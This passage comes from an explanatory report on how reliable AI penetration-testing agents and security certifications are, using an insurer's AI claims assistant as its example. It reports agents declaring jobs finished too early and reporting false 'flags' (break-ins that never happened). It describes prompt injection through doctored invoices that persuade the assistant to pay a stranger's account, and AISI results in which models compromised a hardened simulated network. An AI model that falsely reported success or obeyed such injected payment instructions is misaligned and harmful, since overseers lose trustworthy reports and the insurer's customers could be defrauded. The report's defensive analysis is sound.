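| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 | Declared the job finished too early |

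These are small or older models, and current ones would probably do better on such an easy target. But the target was easy for the models of the time too. Even so, 60 of the 400 runs failed to exploit any of the server's three vulnerabilities, and a client who had bought one of those runs would have received a clean report.

Two runs by the same model often disagreed. The qwen model exploited the SQL injection in 44% of its runs, so the chance that two of its runs both succeed or both fail is 0.44² + 0.56², or about 51%. This is barely above the 50% chance that two coin tosses match. For Gemini, which succeeded in 92% of its runs, the chance is 85%.

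Combining several runs catches many of these chance misses. Three qwen runs combined would find the SQL injection about 82% of the time. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) ran testing agents three times on the same targets and found that pooling the results could substantially raise the share of real flaws found. The gain varied a lot, even between two systems built on the same model, and the paper warns that systems that find more flaws may also raise more false alarms.

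Harder flaws need many more runs. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe, 2025) describes how Sean Heelan, a security researcher, asked an OpenAI model 100 times to look for a certain type of flaw in part of the Linux operating system. Eight runs found a flaw that the developers did not know about. At that rate, a tester needs 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once.

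Repeating a test does not help if the tester never tries the right attack. Gemini was the most reliable of Erdem's four models, but it read the password list in only two of its 100 runs and never tried a stolen password on the remote login. The qwen model tried one in 57 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49. Erdem cannot say whether the models or the set-up caused the difference, partly because the control program let qwen remember its whole attack but gave the others only the most recent steps. Another hundred Gemini runs would probably have missed that route again. For a team that wants to cover more attack routes, using different testing tools is better than only repeating the most dependable one.

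A test can also mislead when server errors are mistaken for refusals by the model. An early draft of the paper recorded many of the failed Claude runs as safety refusals, but when Erdem checked the logs, every one was an error message from the provider's overloaded servers. All 61 runs that the overload did not cut short exploited all three weaknesses. As with the unscored attacks that Noumi and colleagues discuss, a test report should list such runs separately and give the number of runs that finished as well as the number that succeeded.

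### Ten professionals on one network

Human testers also disagree. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked them to work for at least ten hours. Several AI agents, including the researchers' own ARTEMIS, attacked the same network under observation.

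Together, the professionals found 49 distinct, valid flaws. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The best tester found 13 and the average was about seven, so a university that had hired one typical tester would have learned of about 14% of the flaws. Fixing everything the best tester found would have left 36 of the 49 open.

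All ten found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a machine, so any of them could have told the university that an intruder could get in. But their lists of what to repair would have differed widely. The lists would probably overlap more on a small system, where ten hours is enough to look at everything.

The amount of overlap between two testers can itself provide an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the builder's testers find 12 flaws, the insurer's find 10, and six appear on both lists. The insurer's testers found half of the builder's 12, which suggests that they find about half of all the flaws, so their 10 implies a total of about 20. In general, if two testers find *a* and *b* flaws and share *m* of them, the estimated total is

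*a* × *b* / *m*.

The two lists contain 16 distinct flaws, so about four remain. The estimate assumes that the testers work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, as the two that most of the professionals found evidently were. The testers' findings then overlap more than they would by chance, so the estimate is too low. The method also works only if the insurer's testers don't see the builder's findings until they finish, although they should have the builder's documentation from the start.

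ARTEMIS came second overall with nine valid flaws, ahead of nine of the ten people. The researchers' score rewarded technically difficult attacks, and by number of valid flaws alone ARTEMIS would have come third. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. False alarms made up 18% of the reports from the better version and 45% from another, while eight of the ten people submitted none. These agents used 2025 models, so the comparison is more useful as evidence about people than as a current ranking.

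### Break-ins that never happened

False alarms are a particular problem when nobody checks the tester's work. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source systems for automated penetration testing and two general AI coding agents on the same challenges. Each challenge contained a "flag", a secret string that a tester could obtain only by breaking in. More than 15 researchers spent four months reading over 1,500 attack logs.

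Eight of the 13 systems reported a false flag on at least one challenge, often because they misidentified ordinary text as the secret. Some then stopped as if they had succeeded, so a false alarm can also cause a tester to miss a real flaw. Using stronger models did not eliminate the problem.

The systems also stalled in about 83% of attempts at break-ins that required combining several flaws. When the target had a publicly known flaw, about 57% of attempts identified it but could not build a working attack. A report based on such an attempt would list a real flaw without showing what harm it could do.

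Buyers also can't judge a testing tool by its complexity. The two coding agents had only brief instructions, but they scored 72 and 69 and beat most of the specialised systems. Three of six systems improved when the researchers removed their built-in libraries of security knowledge, because irrelevant entries had led them to look for the wrong flaws.

A client can use the researchers' method to choose a tester. The builder plants a few flaws in a test copy of the claims assistant, such as a payment function that accepts a duplicate claim, and the insurer counts how many each tool finds. The more realistic the planted flaws are, the more informative the count is. Researchers' lists of flaws can also be incomplete. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), agents found real flaws that were missing from the benchmark's reference list, including previously unknown ones. One was in ComfyUI, a popular application,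 and could let an attacker tamper with its files. Most of the agents also did much better after the researchers gave them the addresses of the vulnerable pages, which supports giving testers documentation.

### A network that only the newer models could break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to measure what AI models can attack without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

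GPT-6.2 Astra compromised that network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). An unrelated fault stopped one further run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

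A company that had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have received a clean report on every attempt, but a newer model would still have broken in. A clean report shows what that tester could not do at the time, and it can become outdated even if nobody changes the system.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team to detect or respond to intruders. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no passwords. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and one Windows protection was off for technical reasons. However, the network had no staff to trick and no forgotten old systems, both of which often help attackers in real companies. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate above about 78%,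 at 95% confidence, but only for this network under these conditions.

Other tests show that the newer models still have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a set of challenges on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 39% of the tasks rated hard and none of those rated elite.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that AISI's result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks unaided. He expects openly available models to reach similar ability during 2027. He advises organisations to review any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier, and the same advice applies to clean penetration tests from that period.

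### Which results apply to AI applications

The success rates, times and prices in these experiments apply to ordinary servers, websites and networks. They still matter to the insurer, because the claims assistant runs on such a network. An intruder who takes over the server that holds the payment rules doesn't need a doctored invoice. But AISI's result doesn't show how often the assistant would obey one.

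The unreliability of testers carries over to tests of AI systems because it comes from the tester rather than the target. An AI target adds its own randomness. Suppose a testing agent tries the right attack in 44% of its runs, as qwen did with the SQL injection. Against an ordinary flaw that works every time, six runs give more than a 95% chance of at least one success. If the target is a language model on which the attack works only 5% of the time, and the agent tries it once per run, the chance of success in each run falls to 2.2%, and the agent needs 135 runs to reach 95%. If the agent makes 20 attempts in each run where it tries the attack, ten runs are enough. Testers of an AI application therefore need to repeat each attack within a run as well as repeat the whole run.

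Comparing different testers is probably useful here too, because an invoice can be doctored in many ways and different testers will try different ones. Reported successes also need to be verified, and testers can use a payment log for this as they use a flag in an experiment. In experiments, adaptive attackers, who change their methods in response to a defence, have repeatedly broken defences that had passed tests with a fixed set of attacks.

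### More findings than anyone can repair

Testing is becoming cheap enough for a client's own security team to do often. A full manual test usually costs between $2,500 and $50,000, according to Peng and colleagues. At $168 each, $2,500 would buy 14 runs of the kind AISI measured, not counting the cost of staff to set up the tests, watch them and check the results. Ordinary customers also can't switch off a model's safeguards as AISI did, and two of the agents that Lin and colleagues tried refused to do the work. Anthropic has a programme that gives approved security professionals fewer restrictions, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), so a client team may need to apply for access before scheduling tests.

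Fixing flaws is not getting easier as quickly as finding them, as an Anthropic project shows. Since April 2026, Project Glasswing has let selected companies and open-source projects use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and records its findings in a public register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis of the register as of 2 November, which counted 5,276 flaws after removing duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, another 4,866 had been reported to the software's maintainers, and 193 had yet to be reported. Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. Only 15 of the fixes had come since September, while the register grew by 4,613 entries.

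The 4% figure comes from VulnCheck, a security company, and needs some care. Maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest entries. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything at once, so some of the unfixed flaws may not be real. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that the register omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. The figure therefore describes open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, and is not a repair rate for paid builders. But Anthropic itself described "the relative ease of finding vulnerabilities compared with the difficulty of fixing them" as a major challenge.

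Some of the work falls on the people who check whether reports are true. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received through the project. Nineteen did not describe vulnerabilities, and he confirmed six as low in severity.

A builder whose clients all test every week could have the same problem. Suppose the insurer's tool sends 20 reports a week and 55% of them are valid, the same share as for the weaker version of ARTEMIS. The builder has 40 hours a week for this work, and needs two hours to dismiss a false report and five to repair a real flaw (these hours are invented).

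| | Builder checks the reports | Insurer checks them first |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws reported each week | 11 | 11 |
| Builder's time spent on false reports | 18 hours | None |
| Repairs each week | 4.4 | 8 |
| Unrepaired flaws after ten weeks | 66 | 30 |

The backlog grows either way, but more than twice as fast if the builder has to sort out the insurer's false alarms. Whoever runs a test should therefore reproduce each finding before passing it on. If the insurer also wants to clear the backlog, it has to pay for more of the builder's time. It might do better to test every second week and spend the savings on repairs.

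A client who demands that the builder repair flaws in the order they were reported may delay the few repairs that matter. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had exploited only two. For flaws in systems exposed to the internet, the NCSC now advises organisations to install available repairs within hours, whereas Cobalt's clients took a median of 36 days to repair a high-risk AI finding. While the builder works, the insurer can reduce some of the risk itself by lowering the payment limit or disconnecting the mailbox.

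One repair may also resolve many reports. If a testing agent finds 20 wordings that persuade the claims assistant to pay a stranger's account, the insurer should send them to the builder as one finding, because a single check in the payment function would stop them all.

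## Whether certificates have meant better security

A client that accepts a supplier's certificate instead of running its own tests assumes that certified suppliers are more secure than uncertified ones. To check that assumption, a researcher needs a list of certified firms, a group of comparable uncertified firms, and a measure of security that doesn't come from the certifier.

### Seals on websites

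*Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) had all three. In the early 2000s, websites paid up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which they displayed on sign-up and checkout pages. Edelman took about half a million of the most visited sites and compared those with the seal to those without it. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs gave each sign-up form its own email address and counted the junk mail that followed. They also installed each download on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

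| Seal | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained after Edelman adjusted for popularity and type of web address. TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which can fail automated tests in more ways. When he compared only sites with downloads or email forms, the estimated effect shrank by about a third but was still statistically significant. Complexity explains some of the gap, and differences that Edelman couldn't measure may explain more.

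SiteAdvisor also tested for practices that TRUSTe did not regulate. A site could send new members hundreds of emails a week and still qualify for the TRUSTe seal. Visitors didn't know this and seem to have read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. Clients may misread an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in much the same way.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right. If the weakest sites are the most eager to apply, certification can improve each of them and still leave them worse as a group than the sites that never applied. A client choosing between suppliers is in the position of a visitor deciding what to infer from the seal, which is what Edelman's figures address. TRUSTe's figures concern what certification does to a site.

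Certified sites also became less trustworthy over time. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. Edelman judged the older members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that less reputable firms could then profit from it because users learn slowly. TRUSTe did little to stop them, revoking two certificates in ten years and requiring no changes in response to 3,416 complaints received since January 2003.

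BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined its applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, though the evidence is weak. At the general rate of 2.5%, about seven of its 287 sites would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Few sites bought the stricter seal, and the bureau later closed it to new applicants.

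### When a certificate should reassure a buyer

Edelman uses probability theory to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if trustworthy firms hold it more often than untrustworthy ones do. In his data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

The condition also applies to builders of AI applications. Suppose that 80% of builders are careful and that 60% of the careful ones have a SOC 2 report (these figures are invented). What the insurer should infer from a report depends on what share of careless builders also have one.

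| Careless builders with a report | Chance that a builder with a report is careful | Chance that a builder without one is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 67% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 73% | 94% |

In the bottom row, the insurer would do better to choose a builder without a report. This can happen if careless firms need a report to win customers, careful firms can rely on their reputation, and lenient auditors make reports easy to get. The insurer can't tell which row describes its market, so it has to look at how hard the report was to get.

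### Why breaches are a poor measure

Edelman's comparison would be harder to repeat for SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, because an automated visitor can't look inside a company's servers. Researchers would have to count breaches, and public counts are incomplete. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026), which draws on filings with US states and the federal health department, warns that many breaches never appear, especially those that affect too few people to meet a state's reporting threshold.

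Differences between firms also distort the count. Large firms are more likely to need a certificate, and they attract more attackers and have more systems to break into. Careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look effective even if it didn't improve security.

Certification can also make a firm better at noticing breaches. Suppose that 10 of every 100 uncertified firms suffer a breach and half of them notice, so five report one. If certification cuts the 10 to seven but nine in ten victims now notice, about six report one. The certified firms would report more breaches despite suffering fewer. To measure the effect of certification, a researcher would have to compare firms of similar size and business, ideally before and after certification, and have someone other than the firms look for the breaches.

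### HITRUST's breach rate

HITRUST has better data than most certifiers because it reviews every assessment and issues every certificate itself. According to its *2026 Trust Report* (2026), 0.38% of its certified environments (the parts of firms' systems that the certificates cover) reported a breach in 2025, down from 0.59% in 2024 and 0.64% in both 2022 and 2023.

HITRUST compares this with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of companies had suffered a breach, and concludes that its certification makes a breach materially less likely. The gap is large, but the two sets of figures measure different things.

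The surveys measure breaches per company, whereas HITRUST measures them per certified environment. At HITRUST's rate of 0.38%, a company would need about 134 independent systems to have a 40% chance of at least one breach a year. Most companies have far fewer, so the difference in units explains only part of the gap. The British survey on HITRUST's list also counts attacks, many of which fail.

HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Certificate holders must report them under their contracts, assessors ask about them a year after an r2 assessment (the largest type), and HITRUST monitors public sources. For its smaller assessments, it relies mainly on firms to report honestly and on public sources. Firms also can't report breaches they haven't found. HITRUST cites an IBM figure of 279 days to identify a health-care breach. At that pace, a firm would discover an intrusion from April 2025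 in January 2026.

Self-selection also matters, because firms choose whether to apply and which environment to submit, and they are unlikely to submit the one that worries them most.

HITRUST also checked the 50 largest health-care breaches listed on a US government website in 2025 and found that none occurred in a certified environment. It is hard to tell whether this is impressive without knowing what share of comparable systems HITRUST certifies. If the share were 1% and certification made no difference, there would still be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 breaches occurred in a certified environment.

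The fall from 0.64% to 0.38% is more informative than the comparison with surveys, because HITRUST apparently counted in much the same way each year. The fall could reflect better security or a change in which firms apply. The figures show that holders of these certificates rarely report breaches, which is mildly reassuring, but they don't show how many breaches certification prevented.

### The accusation against Delve

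Researchers who compare certified and uncertified firms assume that the audits were genuine. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that sold software for getting through audits quickly, of faking much of the process. Delve had raised $32 million the year before, at a valuation of about $300 million.

In the Substack post *Delve*, DeepDelver writes on behalf of people who had used the product and were surprised at how little work it took to become "compliant". The post describes ready-made forms that customers only had to save. Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) summarises much more serious allegations, that Delve gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never happened, and drafted the auditors' conclusions before any independent review. DeepDelver says a leaked spreadsheet gave access to hundreds of confidential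 draft reports, and that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical mistakes. The post also accuses two audit firms, Accorp and Gradient, of approving reports without checking them.

Delve denies this. It says it collects information for auditors and provides templates, and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. Its executives later called the material "a mix of fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to Observatorio Global's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

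Identical text doesn't settle whether the allegations are true. SOC 2 reports contain a lot of standard wording, and two companies that use the same software may have similar controls. Better evidence would come from the parts that should differ, such as the description of each company's system, the number of items the auditor sampled and the exceptions. If even 5% of honest reports contained an exception, an auditor would have less than a 1% chance of issuing 100 honest reports in a row without one. Investigators with the auditors' working papers could also check the most damaging allegation, that the conclusions were written before the evidence was collected.

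### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, asked it to leave. Hills reports that Garry Tan, who runs the programme, confirmed this and cited a breakdown of trust. Inc. reports that three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced moves to rival platforms. Delve offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, and said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network. Its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, which is an admission of poor quality but not of fraud. Corporate Compliance Insights stresses that the allegations remain unproven.

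The accounting profession is now paying attention to SOC 2 reports in general. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* covers new guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who periodically check other firms' work. The AICPA planned to oversee more of the reviews that involve SOC 2 from 1 June 2026, according to the compliance firm CertPro. In November it also sought comments on new criteria for how a company describes its system in a SOC 2 report, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Better descriptions would help clients see what the report covers, but would not stop an auditor from signing a report without doing the checks.

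RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) points to a conflict of interest that peer review may not remove. Jake Nix, an executive at this compliance consultancy, writes that a growing number of audit firms own shares in the platforms that build their clients' controls. Such an auditor is judging a product it partly owns. Nix's firm competes for the same customers, and he names none of the audit firms, but the insurer can ask its builder's auditor whether the auditor owns such shares.

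### Breaches among Delve's customers

At least two AI companies linked to Delve had serious security incidents within weeks of the accusation.

LiteLLM makes a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI models. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions, which collected passwords, cloud credentials and access keys from the machines that installed them. TechInformed reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the attack to a compromised security scanner in its release process. It said the damage was worse because the build environment was shared, permanent release credentials were stored where the scanner could read them, and the scanner was not fixed to a known version. At the time, LiteLLM stated on its website that it was certified to SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001, and TechCrunch reported that Delve had handled the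 certification.

Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, then confirmed a breach linked to the LiteLLM attack. The breach may have exposed company and user data (Fortune (2026)). Several people have sued Mercor, and ComplianceHub.Wiki describes one class action that connects Mercor, LiteLLM and Delve. The court may test some of the claims about Delve.

The other customer was Context AI, whose product hackers used to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites. Trend Micro says the attack began with password-stealing malware at Context AI and lasted about two months, though some steps in its timeline rest on a single source. The hackers then used an employee's Google account to enter some of Vercel's internal systems. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Context AI confirmed it had been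 a Delve customer and had since hired a new compliance platform and an independent audit firm.

These incidents don't show that bad audits caused the breaches. One user told DeepDelver's readers that 493 companies might be involved. If each had a 1% chance of a publicised breach in a year, there would be about a 20% chance that at least two would have one in a given two-month period. Journalists were also looking for Delve customers by then, so they were more likely to notice these breaches.

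A proper audit might not have stopped the attack on LiteLLM either. A good auditor could have noticed the permanent credentials, but SOC 2 lets each company choose its own controls, and an auditor could have given a clean opinion on a release process with an unfixed scanner. Still, the Delve connection shows that LiteLLM's customers had less evidence of its security than they thought. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that the company would seek both certifications again and find independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

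### What buyers ask for and what they read

Riveron's *Generating Revenue By Building Trust* lists stalled deals, repeated security questionnaires and new contract terms on security as signs that a company needs SOC 2. One of Riveron's clients risked losing one of its largest customers without a Type II report. Riveron sells this advice and gives examples instead of survey figures. It also says a Type I report may arrive only 30 to 60 days sooner than a Type II, so an insurer that can wait two months loses little by insisting on the better report.

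Surveys suggest that buyers know little about their suppliers. HITRUST quotes a survey by Panorays, which sells supplier-risk software, in which 3% of organisations had full insight into their supply chain. In another, by the World Economic Forum, 54% of large organisations called supply-chain problems the biggest barrier to resisting cyber-attacks. These figures don't measure whether buyers read the reports they collect.

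The evidence on how carefully clients read the reports is weaker. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, says that organisations may accept reports without checking their scope or method, and that purchasing teams may value speed over rigour. This matches the experience of the auditors and consultants it draws on, but the article gives no figures for how often it happens.

The best evidence on who tests AI applications is still the testing firms' own casework. It shows that some buyers arrange tests, such as a retailer that had Kroll test a chatbot it had bought, but not how many do.

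### The case for certificates

Certification's defenders can fairly say that it forces firms to put basic controls in place, and HITRUST's data support this to some extent. Firms that returned for another assessment in 2025 had 11% fewer required repairs than the average customer for the largest type of assessment and 50% fewer for the middle one. Some of the weaker firms may not have come back, which would produce the same pattern. But paying someone to look for missing controls probably leads some firms to add them, and one of the most common shortcomings, failing to review who has access to what, is easy to fix.

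Buyers can also enforce certification through their contracts. The insurer can require a current report, demand explanations of exceptions and stop paying if the builder loses its certificate. LiteLLM and Context AI arranged new examinations soon after the accusation against Delve, which suggests that they cared what customers thought of their reports. Enforcement against the certifier is harder. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its seals, and Edelman suggested making certifiers liable for negligent mistakes.

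The third defence is that fraud is rare. The commentary on Mondaq suggests that it is, but says nobody can tell how widespread it might be. Even rare fraud can affect most large buyers. If 2% of reports were worthless, an insurer with 50 certified suppliers would have about a 64% chance of relying on at least one worthless report.

Edelman's comparison of two seals suggests that the amount of checking matters more than having a certificate. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, and its members were worse than average. BBBOnLine checked more thoroughly, and its members were, if anything, better than average. The Delve allegations, if true, describe the extreme case, in which no independent person checked anything. On this evidence, a certificate deserves some weight when the insurer can establish who checked what and when, but very little when the insurer has only a logo on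 the builder's website.

### Reading a certificate

Suppose that in December 2026 the builder of the claims assistant sends the insurer a SOC 2 Type II report whose cover page looks clean. A careful reader might find the following.

| Item | What the insurer finds | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The system description covers the builder's customer portal and doesn't mention the claims assistant | Asks which of the tested controls also apply to the assistant, and for evidence |
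| Dates | The audit period ended on 31 March, and the assistant launched in August | Asks for a signed list of changes since March, and the date of the next report |
| Carve-outs | The report excludes the cloud company and the model provider | Obtains their reports, or records that it has no audit evidence for them |
| Exceptions | In three of 25 sampled cases, the builder closed a departing employee's account late | Asks what happened in all the other cases and whether anyone used the open accounts |
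| Auditor | An unfamiliar firm that the builder's compliance platform recommended | Checks the firm's standing and asks about financial ties to the platform |
| Version | The penetration test in the builder's file used a model that it replaced in September | Has the current version tested before connecting it to live claims |

The exception needs more attention than its wording may suggest. Three late account closures in a sample of 25 is 12%, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The auditor may still have given a clean opinion, because a company can miss one control and meet the overall criterion through others. The insurer has to decide whether the exception matters for the claims assistant, and it does if a former employee of the builder could still log in and change the payment rules.

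A report with no exceptions isn't necessarily better. The commentary on Mondaq advises curiosity when dozens of organisations all report no incidents. The insurer can ask the builder for the auditor's sample sizes and a few of the underlying records, and can compare the report with any other it has from the same auditor. Identical descriptions of two very different companies would need explaining.

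The insurer can check the auditor's standing in a few minutes. For SOC 2, the AICPA keeps a public file of peer reviews. The website SOC 2 Auditors advises searching the file for the firm's legal name and checking that the firm is enrolled, that its latest review is no more than three years old, and what the review covered. Some firms are enrolled through state societies and don't appear, so the insurer should ask a missing firm for proof before rejecting it. For ISO/IEC 27001, the insurer can look up the certificate in IAF CertSearch, an international database, and confirm that an accredited body issued it. It should also ask the auditor whether it signed the report, using contact details from the public register rather than the report.

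If the builder has a HITRUST certificate instead, the insurer should ask for the corrective action plans, which cover the repairs HITRUST still expects after issuing the certificate. In 2025, 56% of HITRUST assessments had at least one such plan.

None of these checks can show how the September model responds to white text on an invoice. If the builder hasn't tested that version, the insurer should keep a clerk reviewing every payment until someone has.
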